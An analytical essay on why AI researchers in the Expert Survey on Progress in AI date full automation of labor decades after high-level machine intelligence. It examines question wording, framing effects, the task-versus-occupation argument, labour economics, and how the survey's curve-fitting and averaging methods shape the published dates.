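# Why AI researchers date the automation of all occupations decades after human-level machine intelligence

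## The two survey questions and the dates they produced

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it with various collaborators since 2016. The survey asks in two forms when machines will be able to do all the work that people do. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive, the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate the date of "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

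That puts 69 years between two events that sound almost the same. If machines can do every task in an electrician's day better and more cheaply than the electrician can, it is hard to see what is left of the occupation to automate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the survey, call the difference surprising in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and write that they do not know what accounts for it. In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the FAOL date fell more than sixty years after the HLMI date.

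### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which ran in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The 2022 survey drew 738 respondents from NIPS (by then renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and 2,778 people responded. Researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the 2023 dates should be comparable with the earlier ones.

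AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. The team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each respondent $50. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep strong views on any particular question from affecting who took part. The sample could still be skewed because so few responded, and the respondents are experts in building AI, with no special training in forecasting it.

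A skewed sample, however, matters much less for the gap between the two dates than for either date alone. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The two dates therefore come from different people, and nobody had to contradict themselves to produce them. But because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should hold roughly the same views about AI, and any bias in who takes the survey should affect both about equally. Selective skipping is also unlikely to explain the gap, since on average 96% of the people who saw a standard question in 2023 answered it. The gap must come from the questions themselves or from what surrounds them on the screen.

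### What the definitions include and leave out

Respondents in the HLMI group read that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those in the FAOL group first read a definition that applies the same standard to a single occupation, which is "fully automatable" once machines that outdo people at it, and at a lower cost, "could be built". Full automation of labor is the point when every occupation meets that standard.

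Both definitions set a high bar, excluding machines that need human supervision and machines that outperform people but cost more. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues adapted their definition of HLMI from an earlier survey, which defined it as a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They made it stricter by requiring machines to do all of the work rather than most of it, and to do it better than people rather than at least as well. They also replaced professions with tasks.

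Two further instructions appear in both blocks of questions, and they narrow the matter a good deal.

One instruction tells respondents to ignore any aspect of the work for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. A court would reject a machine juror however well it weighed the evidence, but respondents are not supposed to push back either date for that reason. The same should apply to priests and nannies, to the extent that people want a human in the role simply for being human.

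The other instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Feasibility means that machines could do the work, and adoption means that people use them for it. On this definition, full automation of labor could arrive while every truck still had a human driver, because of regulation, union contracts, or because nobody had built enough of the machines. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the FAOL group gets this instruction twice. The reminder comes when respondents have to name an occupation they think will be among the last to become automatable.

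AI Impacts asked about what machines could do in both the HLMI and FAOL questions, but readers of the results still lose sight of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report that reviews forecasting methods for decision-makers, wrongly describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The mistake is easy to make because it would explain the gap between the dates, since employers could plausibly take several decades to deploy machines that were already capable. Some respondents may have made the same mistake despite the reminder.

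AI Impacts seems to have intended the FAOL question as a second way to measure when respondents expect HLMI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues call the two questions "logically similar" and list the occupations question among three ways of eliciting an HLMI forecast. In the 2022 questionnaire, the designers labeled the FAOL block "HLMI via jobs".

The third method extrapolates from past progress. Respondents estimate what fraction of the way to human-level ability their own area of AI has come, on the tasks it studies, since they started working in it. A straight-line projection from that fraction gives a date. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years when respondents were asked about HLMI directly and 93 when they were asked about occupations. The projection is crude because it covers one area at a time and ignores any acceleration, so its closeness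 to the HLMI figure may be partly luck. Still, the occupations question is the outlier among these three attempts to measure something like human-level AI.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Each question about timing also comes in two framings, and respondents are again randomly assigned to one. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing.

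In principle, the choice of framing should make no difference to a respondent's forecast. Let F(t) be the respondent's probability that HLMI will exist within t years. The fixed-years framing collects F(10), F(20) and F(40), while the fixed-probabilities framing collects the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so someone with a settled curve in mind could answer under either framing without changing their view.

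Among the HLMI respondents of 2023, those given the fixed-years framing put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years away. This is a framing effect, a difference caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found the same effect in all their prediction questions in 2016. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged over the two. AI Impacts has kept both framings since, and each respondent gets only one throughout the survey to limit confusion.

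The FAOL question also uses both framings. Its fixed years are 10, 20 and 50, so the last horizon is ten years longer than for HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities version, FAOL respondents also see the percentages described as a small, even or high chance.

### The dates

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three points and averages the curves into an aggregate forecast. All the dates below come from this forecast.

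| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 on HLMI, 774 on FAOL) | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Published versions of two of these dates differ by a year or two. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the 2016 FAOL date as both 2136 and 2138. The original result was 122 years from 2016, which gives 2138. For the 2022 HLMI date, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) has 2059, or 37 years from the survey, while the later paper has 2060. That first announcement also left the FAOL answers out of its headline forecast, and acknowledged in passing that this biased the figure, because the FAOL dates had been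 much later than the HLMI dates in 2016.

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. By 2023, the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2022–2023 shifts among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, and neither appears to be due to chance (p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL). The gap appears in all three surveys, but its size varies, mostly because the FAOL date moves more. If the two dates estimate the same quantity, they should move together more closely.

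At a 10% chance the gap is far smaller: 11 years in 2016, 21 in 2022 and 10 in 2023. But when the dates are counted from the survey year, the two groups differ by a similar ratio at 10% and 50%. In 2023 the 10% points were about 4 years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, and the 50% points were 24 and 93 years away, so the FAOL dates were between three and four times as far off. The 2016 answers show a similar pattern with a smaller multiple (9 years against 20, and 45 against 122). The groups therefore disagree even about the early dates, and the disagreement looks more like a stretching of the whole timescale than a fixed delay between the two events.

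The gap between the two dates also appears within groups of researchers who disagree widely about when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation of labor in 104. Those who had taken it in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and full automation of labor in 169.

A fourth wave followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results, and its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates have moved earlier again. The announcement gives no date for HLMI or FAOL, so the table stops at 2023.

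### Where the two blocks of questions differ

Apart from the small differences in horizons and labels, three things separate what the two groups had in front of them.

Only the HLMI respondents read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents who thought that a war or an economic collapse might halt research for decades could therefore account for that in their answers.

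The HLMI respondents were also asked their question directly, whereas the FAOL respondents answered a series of other questions first. They estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimated dates for it. They then read the definition of full automation of labor and said when they expected it.

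And the definitions themselves have different objects, every task in the one case and every occupation in the other.

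## Whether automating every task means automating every occupation

There is a short argument that automating every occupation cannot be harder than automating every task. If it were harder, a later date for FAOL would make sense.

An occupation is either one complex task or a bundle of smaller ones, so once machines outperform people at every task, they also outperform them at every occupation. FAOL therefore arrives no later than HLMI. It may well arrive earlier, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any job, and machines would have to master those too before they counted as HLMI.

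AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says that HLMI is "logically required to be after full automation of labor", and describes all occupations as "presumably a subset of all tasks". It also notes that respondents dated HLMI earlier than the automation of one particular occupation, AI researcher, which should be just as impossible. Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 paper, where they write that achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to "suggest being close", and that participants may think of the two as less closely connected. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which reanalyses the 2023 answers, treats tasks and occupations as two framings of a single question.

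The wording of the definitions favors the strict version. In defining a fully automatable occupation, AI Impacts calls the occupation itself "the task" that machines could carry out. Read literally, FAOL is also easier to meet than HLMI, because it requires only that such machines "could be built", whereas HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" the work.

### Testing the argument on the 2023 answers

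No respondent answered both questions, but the argument still has a consequence for averages. Let H(t) be one person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and L(t) the same person's probability for full automation of labor. If HLMI implies FAOL, then every future in which HLMI arrives within t years is also a future in which FAOL has arrived by then. So for every t,

H(t) ≤ L(t).

If this holds for each person, it holds for the average person too. Because the groups were assigned at random, the HLMI group's mean probability should be no higher than the FAOL group's, apart from sampling error.

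Adamczewski gives the mean answers of the 2023 respondents who had the fixed-years framing and so stated probabilities directly:

| Years from the survey | Mean probability of HLMI | Mean probability of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| 40 | 54.6% | not asked |
| 50 | not asked | 24.7% |

At both 10 and 20 years, the HLMI figure is about three times the FAOL figure, when it should be no higher. At the last horizon, FAOL gets less than half the probability that HLMI does, even with ten extra years. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the differences are 12 and 22 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the two means cannot be more than about 3 points if about half of each group had this framing. Curve fitting could not have produced the discrepancy either, because these are raw answers. The comparison is slightly unfair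 because only the HLMI group read the instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

So the respondents as a group did not answer as if HLMI implied FAOL. They might have had a good reason if one of the premises is false.

### Whether a job contains anything besides tasks

A list of an electrician's tasks might include running cable, fitting sockets and testing circuits. It might well omit diagnosing why the kitchen lights keep tripping the breaker, deciding whether the old wiring needs replacing, and agreeing with the plumber on who works on the wall first. Someone could therefore build a machine for every task on the list without automating the electrician's whole job.

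Economists who measure how exposed jobs are to AI also worry that an occupation may be more than a list of tasks. The most widely cited scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated what share of each occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, quote a warning from that paper: "It is unclear to what extent occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks". If they cannot be, the scores are largely invalid. Lund and colleagues add that a list of tasks misses the "connective tissue" between them, such as judgment, trust and knowledge that workers cannot fully put into words. They also describe a replication that used three newer models as raters, which disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

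These are good objections to lists of tasks, but HLMI covers every task, whether or not anyone has written it down. Finding the fault in a circuit is a task, since an electrician can do it well or badly and charges for it. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, start from the statement that "every job is a bundle of tasks". The tasks they list for a plumber include diagnosing problems, estimating costs, scheduling appointments and explaining things to customers, and those for a radiologist include coordinating with other physicians and managing staff. On this account, deciding what needs doing and fitting the parts of a job together are also tasks, so machines that do every task do these as well.

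A respondent could treat the two events as separate by taking "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, with a given input and a clear test of success. AI researchers often use the word this way at work, where a "task" is something to train a model on and score. HLMI would then leave out much of what makes their own job hard, such as choosing a problem worth a year's effort or noticing that an odd result matters, so it could easily arrive long before a machine could replace an AI researcher.

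AI Impacts uses the word more loosely. Its 2016 list of AI tasks includes providing phone banking services as well as human operators do, which is most of a job. Another is proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove", so the machine has to choose its own problems. Economists can be just as loose. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, the economist Luis Garicano uses "that task" for all the work of a head of engineering who hires people, buys machines, lays out the plant and negotiates with the workers.

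Some respondents may still have had the narrow reading in mind, just as others may have taken "task" to mean only mental work. That would help explain their answers, but it would not make them right, because a definition that covers "every task" includes the vague ones.

### Answering for the result

Garicano makes a harder objection in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. In his example, an electrician and a plumber on a building project both need the same wall on the same day, and no contract specifies who goes first. A manager has the authority to decide. Garicano calls this kind of authority "not a cognitive task, but an institutional one". The manager must know things that colleagues tell only people they trust, and must be someone others can sue, fire or blame. The losing side must also accept the decision as legitimate. A machine could make better decisions than the manager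 for less money and still lack the trust, accountability and legitimacy that this authority requires.

Similarly, a surgeon operates, decides whether to operate, and answers to the hospital, the licensing board and possibly a court if the patient dies. A machine might do the rest of the job but be unable to take on that accountability.

It is unclear whether the survey counts responsibility for a result as part of an occupation. Taking responsibility somewhat resembles serving on a jury, which respondents are supposed to ignore. But liability does not strictly require a human, since people often sue companies. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire the necessary standing. It lacks equivalents of the corporate registries, professional licenses and courts that support human managers, and those took centuries to build.

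If law and custom determine who can be answerable, then answerability affects adoption, not feasibility. If only humans can ever be answerable, the instruction about jury members excludes it. A respondent who counted it anyway should also have counted it against HLMI, because signing off an audit and certifying that a house's wiring is safe are tasks. Counting it against both would postpone both dates and do little to separate them.

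A ban works in much the same way. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi considers whether respondents expect people to bar AI from fully taking over at least one job. Such a ban would not delay FAOL as the question defines it, because a law against robot judges has no effect on how well a robot could judge. If the question were about adoption, a single barred job would postpone full automation forever, since FAOL requires every occupation.

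### Whether a whole job can cost more than its parts

The argument also assumes that if machines can do each task more cheaply than people, they can do the whole job more cheaply. This may not be true, because the cost of a job also depends on how its tasks are combined.

A machine can be cheaper than a separate worker for each task in a job, yet more expensive than one person who does the whole job. Suppose a job consists of five tasks, and hiring a separate person for each would cost $10 a task, while a machine costs $8. The machine would cost $40 for all five. One person doing all five might charge only $35, because what she learns on one task speeds up the next.

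Garicano gives an example of such savings when he points out that a radiologist who has already talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. He also reports that a customer service firm in Hangzhou has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents for the delicate parts of a conversation. A senior manager there said that separating those parts from the routine ones would require constant switching between AI and human agents, which would cost too much.

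But combining tasks can keep FAOL behind HLMI only if it saves money for people and not for machines. In Hangzhou the cost comes from passing work back and forth between a machine and a person, and it disappears once the machine can handle the whole conversation. A machine that both interviews the patient and reads the scan can also use the interview when reading the scan. Doing the five tasks together is also itself work that somebody pays for. If machines cannot do that work more cheaply than a person, people are still cheaper at one task, and HLMI has not arrived. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the combined work is a task, which brings back the narrow reading.

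Links between tasks can also make it worthwhile to give AI a task that a person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, each done by a person or by AI. A person has to check AI's output, but when AI does several steps in a row, only the last step's output is checked. A data scientist could have AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read just the report. Even if the data scientist is somewhat better than AI at the analysis, doing it by hand would break the chain and add another check, so it may still be cheaper to leave it to AI. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighboring ones.

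Their chains all end with a human check, which "unaided machines" would not have, so the model does not describe full automation. But it shows that comparing costs one step at a time can mislead in either direction. Machines might become the cheaper way to do a whole job while people are still better at parts of it, in which case FAOL could come well before HLMI.

Fixed costs raise a similar problem. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which automating a task requires an upfront expense, such as training or fine-tuning a model, so AI's advantage depends on how much of the task there is to do. Automating a craft with forty practitioners might never repay that expense. But the tasks peculiar to that craft are just as rare, so machines would not do them more cheaply than people either, and HLMI would be delayed too.

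Even if automating whole jobs carries a cost penalty, that penalty might not last long. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, cites an estimate that the cost of a standard computation has fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. At that rate, work that costs ten times as much by machine as by hand would cost the same either way in about three years. Robot bodies are unlikely to get cheaper that fast, so the penalty could last longer in the trades.

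### What happens to a job that loses some of its tasks

Although these objections are so limited, it still seems natural that jobs should outlast their tasks, perhaps partly because they usually have. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the economists' standard framework, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over some of a job's tasks, the job changes but the rest of it remains.

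Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk. Four decades ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine record-keeping and calculation, which computers were about to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39% and their employment has fallen 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13% and their employment has grown 175%.

The effect on each job depended on which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with difficult reconciliations that fewer people could do. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, and almost anyone could do the counting and stocking that remained. Harford (2025) explains in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that employers group tasks into a job because it is efficient for the same person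 to do them, so taking some away changes the rest.

Automating some tasks can also make the remaining ones more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the final product. A worker whose other tasks are automated can spend more time on those that remain, and may earn more as a result. Radiology seems to have followed this pattern so far. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, according to the talk summary in *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026).

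In all of these cases people still do some of the tasks. Growiec's model shows what changes when they do none. He takes a complex task made of two sub-tasks, neither of which can replace the other. Leaving out some scaling constants, its output is

T = (πT₁^ε + (1 − π)T₂^ε)^(1/ε), with ε < 0,

where T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of each sub-task done and π is the weight on the first. Suppose that machines can do only the first sub-task. Adding machines makes T₁ as large as anyone likes, but because ε is negative, the term containing T₁ shrinks towards zero and output levels off at a ceiling set by T₂. With equal weights and ε = −1, a thousandfold increase in T₁ from an even start does not quite double the output. Human work is the bottleneck, and its share of income rises towards 100%. Once machines can do the second sub-task as well, the ceiling disappears and the human share falls towards zero.

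The transition is abrupt. A job can look secure, and even pay better every year, until machines can do its last remaining task. By definition, HLMI is past that point for every job.

This limits how far the recent work on bundles can explain the late FAOL date. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs whose tasks can be separated at little cost from jobs whose tasks cannot, and conclude that the second kind keeps its human worker. But in their model, whenever AI does one task on its own, a person does the other. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, argues that people may stay employed even if AI is better at every cognitive task, but he accepts that "automation still happens once all the tasks can be performed more cheaply by AI". He doubts that this is enough to end the demand for workers, since computing power may be scarce and better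 used elsewhere, and firms hire people partly because no contract can specify in advance everything they will need done. These are reasons firms might keep employing people whose work machines could do, which the FAOL question does not cover.

Some respondents may have seen radiology and accounting jobs survive the automation of many tasks and concluded that jobs would survive the automation of every task. The survey had no question about reasons, so this is a guess.

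### How long a delay the distinction could justify

A reasonable person could still reject the strict argument. They might think that machines will first master each task separately, and that engineers will need some further time to put the pieces together into a working electrician. This is close to the weaker claim that Grace and colleagues make, that HLMI suggests FAOL is near, and the mean answers can test that claim too. If FAOL follows HLMI by at most d years, then for every t,

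H(t) ≤ L(t + d).

If FAOL followed HLMI by ten years, HLMI within 10 years should be no more likely than FAOL within 20, but the mean probabilities are 18.3% and 12.3%. With a thirty-year delay, HLMI within 20 years should be no more likely than FAOL within 50, but the means are 34.7% and 24.7%. So even allowing thirty years to get from automating every task to automating every occupation does not reconcile the two groups' answers. A forty-year delay is consistent with the only comparison these horizons allow, between HLMI within 10 years (18.3%) and FAOL within 50 (24.7%).

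The engineers seem unlikely to need forty years, because designing robots, writing software and combining separate skills into one system are all tasks that machines would do better and more cheaply than people after HLMI. Setting up courts and licensing boards for machines might well take that long, but respondents were instructed to leave such things out. Carefully distinguishing tasks from occupations could perhaps justify five or ten of the 69 years. The other sixty or so have to come from how respondents understood and answered the questions, or from how AI Impacts turned their answers into dates.

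## How individual answers become a single date

AI Impacts calculated the dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) from hundreds of answers, and another analyst could have made different choices at almost every step. If AI Impacts' choices pushed the FAOL date later but not the HLMI date, part of the 69-year gap would come from the method rather than from what the respondents believe.

### From three answers to a curve

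In 2023, Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data by removing about 1,350 of the 17,793 answers to the timing questions, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probability of an event having happened fell over time, which is impossible. Some people had also typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. This is sensible for most questions, but it would have changed a genuine FAOL answer of 2,500 years to 477.

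Each remaining answer consists of three points, such as a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 46. To get a probability for every other year, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a probability distribution over positive numbers with two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. Its cumulative curve F(t), here the probability that the event has happened within t years, starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. When k = 2 the formula is short:

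F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

A larger θ stretches the curve over more years, and a larger k makes the climb steeper. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, fitting means finding the k and θ that minimize

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

With only two parameters, the curve can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that most of the 2023 fits were acceptable and that more than 15% were extremely poor. In the bad cases, the curve tends to go through two points and miss the third, always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. This gap adds little to the squared error because the two probabilities are only ten percentage points apart, but the odds differ by a factor of 777.

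### From many curves to one date

AI Impacts then averages the curves. For n respondents the aggregate forecast is

G(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the published date is the year in which G reaches 50%. AI Impacts has used this method since the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues described it in their 2017 paper.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 46, while Ben's times for the same probabilities are about three times as long, at 19, 60 and 139 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits both sets of answers almost perfectly, with θ of about 11.9 for Ana and 35.8 for Ben. At 33 years, Ana's curve is at 76% and Ben's is at 24%, so the average of the two curves is 50%. This is 7 years earlier than the midpoint between their own 50% dates, which is 40 years.

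Another respondent, Chloe, could answer in two ways. In one version, she expects automation even later and puts the 50% point 200 years away, with a curve of the same shape. In the other, she writes "never" in all three boxes, and AI Impacts enters 100 million years for her.

| Respondents | Average reaches 50% after | Average reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 33 years | 74 years |
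| Ana, Ben and Chloe ("200 years") | 56 years | 178 years |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe ("never") | 64 years | tens of millions of years |

Adding a skeptic nearly doubles the time to the 50% point. While Chloe's curve is at zero, Ana's and Ben's probabilities must add up to 150% for the average to reach 50%, which happens only once Ana is almost certain and Ben is past even odds. How skeptical Chloe is makes little difference here, since replacing her 200 years with "never" adds only eight years. But her answer is decisive for the 80% point, because Ana and Ben alone can bring the average to 67% at most.

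### Why the FAOL date is more fragile

The real aggregate curves behave in much the same way. Adamczewski's figures for AI Impacts' own method give the years in which each 2023 curve passes three levels. They match the published 50% date for HLMI, but put the one for FAOL at 2110, six years before the published 2116:

| Probability | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
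| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

The FAOL curve is much flatter than the HLMI curve. Between 50% and 80%, the FAOL curve takes 24 years on average to rise one percentage point, while the HLMI curve takes two. Below 50%, the averages are about two years for FAOL and half a year for HLMI. So a small change in who answered, or in how AI Impacts treated their answers, could move the FAOL date by many years but hardly move the HLMI date.

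In the published comparisons, FAOL dates vary more than HLMI dates. Authors from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues differed by a quarter of a year on HLMI and by about six years on FAOL. When Grace and colleagues compared 2022 with 2023 among people given fixed probabilities, they estimated a drop of 12 years for HLMI, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17, and 38 years for FAOL, with an interval from 13 to 62. Fewer people answer the FAOL question (only 97 did in 2016), which adds to the noise.

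AI Impacts coded "never" as 100 million years in 2023, and in 2022 as the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value made no difference to their analysis. As the example of Chloe shows, this is because any very distant date has almost the same effect at the 50% mark.

Very few people seem to have answered "never". The mean FAOL answers in the fixed-probabilities framing are about 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 for 50% and 1.01 million for 90%. If a "never" counts as 100 million years, between 0.5% and 1% of the group would have given that answer, or two to four people out of roughly 390. Leaving them out would bring the 50% date forward by a few years at most. For HLMI, the mean answer at 50% is only 1,310 years, so nobody in that group can have said "never" at that probability.

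#### Answers beyond the last horizon

A much larger group could not answer "never". The fixed-years framing stops at 50 years for FAOL, so these respondents gave no probability for any year after 2073. (The HLMI question stops at 40 years because of a 2016 typo, which AI Impacts has kept so that the surveys stay comparable.) At least half of this group put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 10% or less. For these people, the year in which FAOL reaches a 50% chance is extrapolated from the low end of a curve.

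For a respondent who gives the median answers at the three horizons (0%, 2% and 10%), a gamma curve with k = 2 fits closely and reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181. If that respondent had instead answered 0% at the middle horizon, many curves would fit about equally well. One reaches 50% after 78 years and another after 121, and both stay within about one percentage point of all three answers.

At least 15% of FAOL respondents in the fixed-years framing answered 0% even for 50 years, and therefore 0% for all three periods. Those answers fit any curve that stays flat at zero until 2073, whether it reaches 50% ten years later or ten thousand years later, so the choice of curve depends on the fitting software. These people make up about 7% of all FAOL respondents, and whether their curves are near zero or near 100% in 2116 could move the average by about seven points. The problem is much smaller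 for HLMI, because the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, so about half of that group reached 50% within the period they were asked about.

Adamczewski tried other kinds of curve, and none changed the aggregate much. This suggests that the choice of the gamma distribution matters little, but it gives less support to the extrapolation, since different smooth curves can give similar results for the 22nd century even if the respondents have no view about it.

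#### Two camps

Adamczewski also found that most individual FAOL curves are very low in 2040 and 2060, with a minority much higher. By 2080 and 2100 they have split into one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. He found nothing so polarized for HLMI in any year.

The published 50% for 2116 therefore mostly reflects disagreement between respondents. Few of them put the chance of FAOL by then near 50%. Many have fitted curves that are close to 100% by that year, and about as many have curves that are still close to 0%, so the average is 50%. Some of this polarization may come from the fitting, because a gamma curve can be far steeper than the answers behind it, as with the 99.98% above. The same disagreement explains why the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. By 2500 most of the curves are close to 100%, but a substantial minority are still low enough to hold the average down, as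 Chloe's does in the example.

### Other ways to combine the answers

The simplest alternative is to take the median, or middle, probability for each year. Taking the median year for each probability gives the same result. In the example with all three respondents, the median curve is Ben's, which reaches 50% after 60 years whether Chloe says 200 years or "never".

Other methods also have problems. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a single "never" outweighs every other answer. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But one respondent at exactly 0% makes it zero, and in the ESPAI data nearly every year has curves that are indistinguishable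 from 0% or 100%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a related survey of machine learning researchers, instead takes the medians of the fitted parameters for its subgroup forecasts.

Adamczewski used the median in his 2024 reanalysis, mainly for convenience, and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He also replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. He is much more confident about that change, although it makes almost no difference to the aggregate.

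With both changes, the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL are still very similar to the published ones. Using the median instead of the average has more effect on the years for low and high probabilities. For both questions, and for each of the four named occupations, the median curve starts below the average curve and later rises above it, so the early dates move later and the late dates move earlier. This happens because a few very confident people no longer raise the start of the curve, and a few very doubtful people no longer lower its end.

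### Pooling the two questions

His third change was to merge the HLMI and FAOL questions into one forecast. He resampled the answers to FAOL, which had the smaller group, so that both questions counted equally, and took the median of the combined answers. The result is a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts recommended the work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and according to Adamczewski it plans to use his code for later surveys.

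His main argument for pooling is that people will remember one number from a survey, and given two, they will pick the one that suits them. To see which date gets repeated, he checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles are not many, but the imbalance is large enough that most readers of this literature would never learn that the same survey also produced a date in the 22nd century.

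He also appeals to consistency. AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two for HLMI, and publishes only the combined result. If averaging over that framing effect is acceptable, it is hard to see why averaging over the other would not be.

One objection, which Adamczewski acknowledges, is that respondents may have no settled opinion to average if their answers depend this heavily on the wording. The two cases of merging also differ somewhat, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask about the same event by definition, while HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if the argument from tasks to occupations is sound and respondents read both definitions as written. If some respondents had a narrower event in mind for one question, it is unclear which event the pooled forecast describes. And if one question produces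 worse answers than the other, pooling gives those answers equal weight.

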